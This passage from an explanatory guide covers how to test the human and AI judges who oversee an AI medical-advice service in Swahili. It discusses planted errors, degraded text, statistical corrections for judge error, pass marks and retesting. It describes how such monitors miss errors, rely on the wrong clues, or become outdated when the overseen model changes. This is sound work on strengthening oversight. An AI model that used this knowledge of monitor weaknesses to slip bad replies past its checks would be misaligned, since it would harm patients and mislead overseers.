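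Testers should report results separately for each language, subject and level of difficulty, because an overseer can have a good average and still do poorly in one language, such as Swahili. They should measure difficulty by features of the replies, such as length or the number of claims. If they instead define "difficult" replies as the ones the overseer got wrong, the overseer will do badly on them by definition.

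An overseer should be tested on both single replies and pairs of replies. Pairs test whether it can tell a better reply from a worse one, while single replies also show whether it is too lenient, including whether its scores rise in languages it doesn't know well. The two replies in a pair should be worded differently, because otherwise a reviewer who knows no Swahili could find the error in a Swahili reply just by comparing letters. If the overseer is a model, it should be given each pair in both orders.

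The test should include questions the overseer can't answer, because in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, judge models often did much worse on such questions. The overseer answers each question before seeing any reply, and the tester reports the overseer's verdicts separately for the questions it got right and the ones it got wrong. If the overseer will have reference answers once deployed, it should also have them when it judges replies in the test.

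Finally, part of the test should use text in which invented words replace some of the real ones, following Hu and Nation's method. Different versions can replace 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the words. A model can judge every version of the same reply because it can start each time with no memory of the others, but a person needs different replies at each level, with the levels assigned at random.

Replacing some words in the test replies with invented ones shows how an overseer's accuracy changes when it understands less. Suppose two reviewers both judge 85% of normal replies correctly, but when 5% of the words are replaced, one falls to 82% and the other to 65%. The second reviewer is much less able to cope with a month of harder messages, which a test on normal text would have missed. Replacing only the words that decide the correct judgment, and then only unimportant ones, would show whether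 the overseer is using the right part of the text. If its accuracy stays high without the decisive words, it must be using some other clue.

The degraded versions probably make partial comprehension look safer than it is, because invented words are easier to notice than misread familiar ones.

### How courts and airlines test people

Several professions already test people who work in a second language. The Common European Framework, published by the Council of Europe, describes general ability at six levels from A1 to C2. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has a six-level scale for pilots and air traffic controllers. The main descriptions of the tests for American court interpreters are the Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Examinee Handbook* (2020) for federal courts and the National Center for State Courts' *Court Interpreter Oral Examination* (2012)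 for state courts.

| Scheme | What it tests | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Common European Framework | General reading, listening, speaking and writing | None; schools and employers choose a level |
| Aviation English | Speaking and understanding on the radio, in set phrases and plain language | Level 4 of 6 |
| Federal courts, written exam | Knowledge of English and Spanish, by multiple choice | 75% in each language |
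| Federal courts, oral exam | Interpreting speech and documents | 80% of 220 selected words and phrases |
| State courts, oral exam | Interpreting speech and documents | Usually 70% on each of three parts |

A person's Common European Framework language level is weak evidence of whether they can review medical replies. A reader at B2, the fourth level, can follow the main ideas of a complex text, including technical discussion in their own field, but a reviewer has to notice a single wrong detail.

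A test for overseers should separate language knowledge from performance, as the federal courts do when they certify interpreters. According to U.S. Courts' *Federal Court Interpreter Certification Examination*, candidates must pass the written language exam before they can take the oral one. The oral exam resembles a test with planted errors. Two raters decide whether the candidate correctly conveyed each of 220 words and phrases chosen in advance, including verbs, numbers, legal terms and words that look alike in the two languages.

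A candidate can get 44 of the 220 items wrong and still pass, with no minimum score for any one type of item. In the state exam, saying "June 15" for "June 16" costs one point, the same as missing a piece of slang. That would be a poor rule for testing reviewers of medical replies, because someone with a good vocabulary could miss every reversed negative and still pass. Aviation English tests are stricter in this respect, because the overall result is the lowest of six skill ratings, which include vocabulary and comprehension. But pilots and controllers can ask each other to repeat or rephrase something, and a reviewer reading a finished message can't.

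Court examiners also resolve doubts in the candidate's favour. If the two state raters still disagree after discussion and research, the answer counts as correct. Similarly, New Jersey Courts' *How are the interpreter tests graded?* states that an answer is wrong only if every examiner agrees that it is. Such leniency in testing a medical reviewer would put patients at risk, so it is better to settle the correct verdicts before the test.

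There is less evidence that these schemes predict performance at work. The federal handbook bases the oral exam's validity on how closely its tasks match the job. Judges, lawyers and interpreters review the exam texts, which come from real court documents. That is a good reason to think the exam tests the right skills, but it doesn't establish how many mistakes someone who scored 80% will make in court. The exam's original designers chose 80% as the mark of minimal competence. Wallace's *Competency-Based Education and Assessment* reviewed the state exams, found several limitations and proposed adding assessed coursework.

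Some studies comparing trained interpreters with untrained bilinguals found no difference, while others found that the interpreters did significantly better, particularly in Australia, where many are highly trained. These studies are evidence about training, not about any exam's pass mark. In aviation, ICAO reports that overall implementation of its language rules is above 70%, but this measures whether countries have put the rules in place, not whether pilots at Level 4 misunderstand fewer instructions.

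A certificate can also be for the wrong skill. *TRUST ME I'M CERTIFIED* (2014), a US government guide for buyers of language services, warns of "certified" translators who have never taken a reading test. Similarly, a model chosen to judge Swahili text could have earned its high score for writing Swahili or for judging in English.

### Testing without verified labels

A service may have thousands of replies in one language and nobody available to label them. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow a list of candidate judges before asking experts for help. The judges scored 1,200 responses from an AI coach for dental hygiene students on seven qualities, such as correctness and safety. Three of the judges were open models the researchers ran themselves, and two were commercial, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

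The procedure has six stages. In the first five, the researchers define what to measure, look for unusable scores, compare the open judges with the commercial ones, test for bias towards related models and check whether the final choice depends on the judge. In the last stage, which DeShong and colleagues have not yet carried out, experts grade responses without seeing the judges' scores.

The early stages can expose a broken judge. In four of the six sets, GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response full marks for following instructions, so those scores can't distinguish a better response from a worse one. Another check used 35 responses that ran until they hit the length limit, nearly all of them ending in repeated, unrelated or invented text. On a scale from 0 to 1, four judges scored these responses 0.37 to 0.55 lower for relevance than the others, but Granite-4.2-30B gave them 0.98 and the others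 0.99. GPT-6.1 Sol rated the faulty responses slightly more complete than the others. This check is rough because the faulty responses all came from one of the two coaching models, but it needed no expert labels.

Agreement with the commercial judges is much weaker evidence. On safety, the two commercial judges' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.34, so an open judge could match that without being reliable. Passing is also easier with a small sample. An open judge passes on a quality if the test detects no difference between its agreement with the commercial judges and their agreement with each other. On relevance, Gemma-4-31B's correlation was 0.16 lower than the commercial judges' 0.56, but it passed because the confidence interval for the difference, −0.36 to +0.01, included zero. With fewer responses the interval would be wider, and a worse judge could pass.

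For a service with no labels, planting a small set of errors would probably be more useful than comparing judges again. It takes a fluent expert a few days, and it tests whether the judge notices known errors.

### When the human raters disagree

Verified labels are harder to define when competent people disagree. Researchers often combine several ratings into one, such as the median, and treat it as the correct answer. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found that this can make a judge look better than people. They reanalysed ratings of computer code, code summaries and commit messages (programmers' notes about what they changed and why).

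Six people rated how well each of 400 commit messages explained the reason for a change, on a scale from 0 to 4. On half the messages, their scores differed by at least two points. For these messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63, and the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. (These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa.) Comparing these figures favors GPT-4, because a median of six ratings is less erratic than any one person's rating. When He et al. instead compared each rater with the median of the other five, the human figure rose to 0.57, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

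Selecting disputed items also distorts the comparison between a judge and human raters. If a tester picks items because certain raters disagreed about them, those raters' agreement will necessarily be low, but a judge whose ratings weren't used in the selection doesn't have this disadvantage. On disputed summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two raters to pick the disputed summaries, that rater also beat the baseline, by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for the other.

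Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the human baseline on every quality, although not all the gaps were significant. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better.

For testers who need a single score, He and colleagues propose one that gives less weight to disputed items:

score = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C)

For each item, D is the average distance between the judge's rating and the people's ratings, C is the average distance between the people's ratings, and R is the average distance for a random scorer. The weight w is R − C, or zero if that is negative. A score of 0 means the judge does no better than random scoring, and 1 means its ratings are as close to people's ratings as those are to one another.

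Suppose three people rate each item from 1 to 5, and the random scorer picks each number equally often. All three give the first item a 5, and the judge gives it a 4. Then R is 2, D is 1, C is 0 and w is 2. They give the second item 4, 4 and 3, and the judge gives it a 4, so R is 1.33, D is 0.33, and C and w are both 0.67. They give the third item 1, 3 and 5. These ratings are further apart than random scores would be, so the item's weight is zero. The judge's score is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60.

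Ignoring disputed replies is sensible when comparing judges on style or clarity, but it could be dangerous for medical safety, because those replies may be the ones most likely to hurt someone. He and colleagues recommend reporting results for disputed items separately and leaving those items to people. A medical service should also find out why its experts disagree. If one of them misread the reply, the label needs correcting. If clinical guidance leaves room for both views, the reply has no single correct verdict, and the overseer should pass it on.

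### A test for the Swahili medical reviewer

The test for the reviewer in the painkiller example could use the service's past questions and replies. Women may mix Swahili with English or abbreviate words, so the reviewer should see the original question with each reply. Two clinicians fluent in Swahili would label every reply independently. If they still disagree about a reply after discussing it, it would go into a separate set used to test whether the reviewer refers such replies to a nurse.

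Each planted error would change one detail that matters to the patient's safety.

| Correct reply | Planted error | What the reviewer needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mg | 5,000 mg | Basic knowledge of doses, but no Swahili |
| Paracetamol, late in pregnancy | Ibuprofen | Medical knowledge, but no Swahili |
| *mara mbili* (twice) | *mara tatu* (three times) | A common word, and the correct dose |
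| *baada ya kula* (after eating) | *kabla ya kula* (before eating) | Common words, and how to take the drug |
| *si salama* (is not safe) | *ni salama* (is safe) | The negative, and whether the drug is safe |
| Advice to go to hospital if bleeding starts | The advice is missing | Understanding of the whole reply, and what it should contain |

Every kind of error would appear in an easy and a hard version. A reversed negative is easier to catch if a later sentence warns that the drug can harm the baby, and harder if nothing else in the reply reveals the error. The set would also contain correct replies, including some with harmless rewording and some with rare clinical terms.

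The reviewer would then work through the following parts, in this order.

| Part | Task | Results to report |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers | Answer a sample of the questions in any language | Which questions the reviewer can answer |
| Single replies | Pass each reply, hold it back or refer it to a nurse | Errors caught, by kind and subtlety; good replies held back; disputed replies referred |
| Pairs | Choose the safer of two differently worded replies | Pairwise accuracy, by subject |
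| Degraded replies | Judge new replies in which 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the words are invented | Errors caught and good replies held back at each level |
| Comprehension | Explain in English what some of the replies tell the woman to do, how much, when and under what conditions | Details understood, compared with the verdicts on the same replies |

The comprehension part should include phrases that a learner can confidently misread. *Saa mbili asubuhi* literally means "hour two in the morning", but it refers to 8 a.m., because Swahili speakers count the hours of the day from 6 a.m. A reviewer who explains it as 2 a.m. knows every word, so they would have no reason to refer the reply to anyone.

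During the test, the reviewer should have the same time per message and the same tools as on the job. If those tools include machine translation, half the single replies should come with a translation and half without, to measure how much it helps and which errors it hides. The number of replies needed in each part and the pass mark depend on how serious each kind of mistake is.

A judge model considered for the same job can take the same test, with its prompt and settings fixed. According to *English Language Proficiency Requirements*, pilots and controllers at Level 4 must retake their language test every three years. A fixed interval could suit a human reviewer, but a judge model needs retesting whenever someone changes the model, the prompt or the software that reads its verdicts.

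## From test results to a decision

A reviewer who judges 45 of 50 test replies correctly has scored 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 79% to 96%. Halving the width of that interval takes about four times as many replies.

A perfect score also leaves room for doubt. A reviewer who misses 5% of errors has a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of catching 60 planted errors in a row, so catching all 60 doesn't rule out a miss rate close to 5%. In general, after n errors without a miss, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 planted errors. If the 60 errors include ten of each of six kinds, the reviewer could still be missing about a quarter of any one kind.

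These calculations assume that each error is an independent trial. A reviewer who doesn't know a drug's name may miss every error about it, so a test with 60 errors about the same drug provides less information than a test with 60 errors about different drugs.

### Fitting a curve to the decline

Part of the test replaces some words with invented ones, which gives the reviewer's accuracy at several levels of difficulty. Exam designers have a standard S-shaped curve for such data. Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart (2023), in *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, fit it to the answers of 358 medical students:

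chance of a right answer = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is the steepness of the curve and c is the chance of guessing correctly. For a reviewer choosing between two replies, c is 50%, and the curve runs downhill as the percentage of invented words, x, increases:

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + e^(a(x − b)))

The midpoint, b, is the percentage of invented words at which accuracy has fallen to 75%, halfway between perfect and guessing. The steepness, a, determines how abruptly accuracy falls. It drops from 95% to 55% as the percentage of invented words rises by 4.4/a points. The tester picks the a and b that make the reviewer's actual answers most probable.

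The table shows two invented reviewers with the same midpoint, 10%.

| Invented words | Gradual decline (a = 0.2) | Abrupt decline (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 100% |
| 5% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 7% | 82% | 98% |
| 10% | 75% | 75% |
| 13% | 68% | 52% |
| 20% | 56% | 50% |

The reviewer whose accuracy declines abruptly is better on ordinary messages. But if a new topic raised the share of unknown words from 7% to 13%, that reviewer would lose 45 points of accuracy, while the other would lose only 15.

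A test at 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% has only one level on the steep part of the abrupt curve, so it needs extra levels there, such as 8% and 12%. The formula also assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes on easy text and never does worse than guessing. If the reviewer gets 10% of ordinary replies wrong through carelessness, the curve should start at 90%, or the fit will make the decline look gentler than it is. If accuracy falls clearly below 50%, the data need a different curve.

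### Correcting for the overseer's mistakes

A service may also want to use the reviewer's verdicts to estimate how many of the AI's replies are bad. The share that the reviewer holds back is a poor estimate, because it includes good replies and leaves out missed bad ones. In terms of sensitivity (here, the share of bad replies held back) and specificity (the share of good ones passed),

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

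Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The reviewer in the opening example held back 220 of 1,000 replies, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8. The estimated share of bad replies is (0.22 + 0.8 − 1)/0.4 = 5%, which is correct, since 50 of the replies were bad.

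Chance can push the estimate below zero. It would be −2.5% if the reviewer had held back only 190 replies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, and replaces negative estimates with zero. It also warns that the method assumes both rates stay the same across all 65,704 pairs of items the judge compared.

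The denominator is J, the same quantity that sets the strength of the training signal from a noisy checker. An error of one point in the observed rate becomes an error of 1/J points in the estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the full variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × t(1 − t)/m₀] / J²

Here θ is the true rate, p is the observed rate among n unlabelled replies, s is sensitivity, t is specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled bad and good replies. Because J is squared, a fall in J from 0.8 to 0.2 means the service needs 16 times as much data for the same precision if nothing else changes. In practice it needs more, because a weaker overseer's verdicts are also more erratic.

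Suppose 20% of replies are bad and the service wants to estimate that share to within five percentage points. Checking a random sample by hand would take about 246 labels. The table shows how many hand labels the service would need if it also had unlimited verdicts from a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal.

| J | Sensitivity and specificity | Labels needed, Rogan–Gladen | Labels needed, best unbiased correction | Labels saved by the best correction |
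|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 216 | 115 | 53% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 683 | 181 | 26% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 2,017 | 219 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 9,220 | 240 | 3% |

The judge's accuracy falls in equal steps, but most of its usefulness for this purpose is lost in the first two. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, every judge in the table except the best is worse than no judge. Lee and colleagues show that if the two error rates are equal, the correction can beat hand-checking only if J is above about 0.71. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although the strongest came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

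The better correction in the table is a form of prediction-powered inference (PPI). It starts from the failure rate in the hand-checked sample and adjusts it:

estimate = labelled failure rate + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge does no harm. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this kind of correction is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

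PPI needs labels from a random sample of real replies, so it can't use the results of a qualification test, which has far more bad replies than normal traffic. Rogan–Gladen can use them, since Lee and colleagues show that it stays valid when the share of bad replies changes. But if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the measured sensitivity will be too high and the service will underestimate how many replies are bad.

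The same uncertainty affects decisions about whether an AI system is safe enough. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of replies the judge marks as bad, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty. Suppose a service will approve an AI only if fewer than 10% of its replies are bad, and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly approving one. It has 10,000 verdicts from a judge, plus 200 good and 200 bad labelled replies. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the converted limit is 18%, or 14.8% after the allowance. An AI then needs a true failure rate below about 6% to have a better than even chance of approval. With the reviewer from the opening example, the limit is 24%, or 19.7% after the allowance. That reviewer holds back 20% of good replies, so even an AI with no bad replies would be rejected more often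 than approved.

When labels are scarce, it can help to restrict the judge's error rates to plausible ranges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the AI's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, choosing the values within those ranges that best fit both the labelled and unlabelled replies. Each range is normally a 75% interval calculated from the labelled replies. If a judge caught 36 of 45 bad replies, for example, its sensitivity would have to be between about 72% and 85%.

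On tests of toxic comments and unsafe answers, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, roughly as much as 10% more labels would. Setting separate bounds for cases where the judge was more or less confident lowered the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels. But if the bounds are wrong, they bias the estimate in a way that more data won't fix. When only 5% of replies are bad, a small error in the assumed specificity biases the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity.

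### When the judge is no better than the model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half.

Their argument starts from what a judge's verdicts can reveal. Unlimited verdicts establish exactly how often the judge calls an answer wrong, but only labels can show how often the judge is mistaken. Dorner and colleagues prove that the share of labels saved is therefore at most ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In terms of J, the true failure rate θ and the judge's observed rate p,

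ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge gives the wrong verdict on ten of those 100 answers. The judge is most informative if it flags all ten wrong answers along with ten correct ones, which gives a ρ² of 0.44. If it instead misses five wrong answers and flags five correct ones, ρ² is only 0.20. A judge that passes every answer is also right 90% of the time, but it saves no labels.

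The proof assumes yes-or-no scores, labels from a random sample, and a judge that is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it judges. That last assumption makes most sense when judging is about as hard as answering. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, it could save up to three-quarters of the labels. A good reference answer can make judging easier than answering, and the same reference works for every model that answers the question. The proof doesn't cover Shen and colleagues' method because that method accepts some bias, but its gains are modest.

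Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest share of labels that real judges could save. On MMLU exam questions, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B could save less than half, often much less, except when the leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 could also save less than half on the chat questions in MT-Bench. Newer judges face the same limit if the models they evaluate have improved as much as they have.

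This limit applies to measuring a model's failure rate, not to stopping individual bad replies. The judge that flags 20 answers reduces the number of labels needed by less than half, but it catches every wrong answer.

### Setting the pass mark

Experts often set the pass marks for professional exams. In the Angoff method, each expert estimates the chance that a barely competent candidate would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the average estimates for each question. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* notes that tests for overseas doctors who want to practise in Britain use this method. To set a pass mark for the Swahili reviewer, a panel of nurses and clinicians could estimate the chance that a barely acceptable reviewer would catch each planted error.

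The pass mark depends heavily on who is on the panel. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten lecturers set pass marks ranging from 59% to 81% for the same 120-question exam. Their average was 69.1%, almost the same as the 68.9% average of five language models. That agreement doesn't show that 69% is the right mark. *Insights into the Angoff method* (Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2016) points out that there is no gold standard to compare a pass mark with. In its simulations, panels of about 15 people with mixed expertise were the most precise.

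Tavakol and colleagues review a more basic criticism, that people can't estimate these probabilities accurately. Experts tend to expect too much of candidates on hard questions and too little on easy ones. An Angoff mark also reflects what experts expect of a reviewer, which may not be enough to keep patients safe. To decide what is enough, the service has to consider the harm mistakes could cause.

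Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 replies are bad and a nurse currently reads them all, catching every error. The service wants a reviewer to read them first and pass only doubtful ones to the nurse. Count each reply the nurse reads as one unit of cost and each bad reply sent to a patient as 100. The reviewer's own time is free in this example. Having the nurse read everything costs 1,000 units. With the reviewer, the cost is

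1,000 − 950 × specificity + 4,950 × miss rate

where the miss rate is 1 − sensitivity. The second term is the nurse's time saved on good replies. The third is the harm from missed bad replies, minus the time the nurse would have spent reading them. The reviewer is worth using if

miss rate < 0.192 × specificity

If the reviewer passes 80% of good replies, the limit is a miss rate of 15.4%. The reviewer in the opening example misses 40%, far above that limit.

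This limit applies to the true miss rate, so the pass mark on the test has to be stricter. To be 95% confident that a reviewer's true miss rate is under 15.4%, the service can allow only four misses in 60 planted errors, or 6.7%. That rule would reject many suitable reviewers. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 10% would pass only about 27% of the time. With 240 planted errors, the service could allow 27 misses, and the same reviewer would pass about 78% of the time. A larger test therefore mainly protects good reviewers from failing by chance.

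The limit also depends on how often the AI gives bad replies. If 100 of every 1,000 replies were bad instead of 50, the reviewer's miss rate would have to be below 7.3%. A reviewer who misses 10% of errors would then no longer be worth using, even though their miss rate had not changed.

### When the results expire

A new version of the overseen AI can make test results out of date, even if the overseer stays the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge the reasoning of two models on exam questions. In biology, Mistral's J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for Gemma 3. When Fiedler used the error rates measured on Qwen to correct both models' scores, Gemma appeared to be 33 points less accurate than Qwen (confidence interval 19 to 49), although it was actually five points more accurate.

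The subject also matters. In maths, the same judge's J was 0.52 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma, so a good result in maths would have been little guide to biology. A new language needs a complete new test, because judges that were almost equally good in English differed widely in Basque.

A model's test results can change even from one institution to another. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The best agreement with human marks was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more. GPT-5.4 was the best of the three models at Cambridge and the worst at Manchester Metropolitan.

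Changing a judge model's instructions can matter as much as changing the model. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models that marked essays without a mark scheme were off by 10 to 25 marks out of 100 on average. With a mark scheme and anchors for the scale, they were off by 3 to 6. According to the paper, marks closer to the human scale don't prove that a judge can tell strong essays from weak ones.

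A retest needs enough planted errors to detect a meaningful decline. With about 200 in each of the two tests, the service has an 80% chance of noticing that an overseer's detection rate has dropped from 90% to 80%. The errors should be new each time, or a human reviewer may remember them.

Between tests, a change in the share of replies held back is a useful warning, but it doesn't show the cause. Suppose the reviewer in the opening example starts holding back 30% of replies instead of 22%. The AI may have become much worse, with 25% of its replies now bad instead of 5%. Or the AI may be the same and the reviewer stricter, passing 72% of good replies instead of 80%. A fluent nurse could find out which by checking 30 of the held replies. About 15 would be bad if the AI had become worse, but only about three if the reviewer had become stricter.
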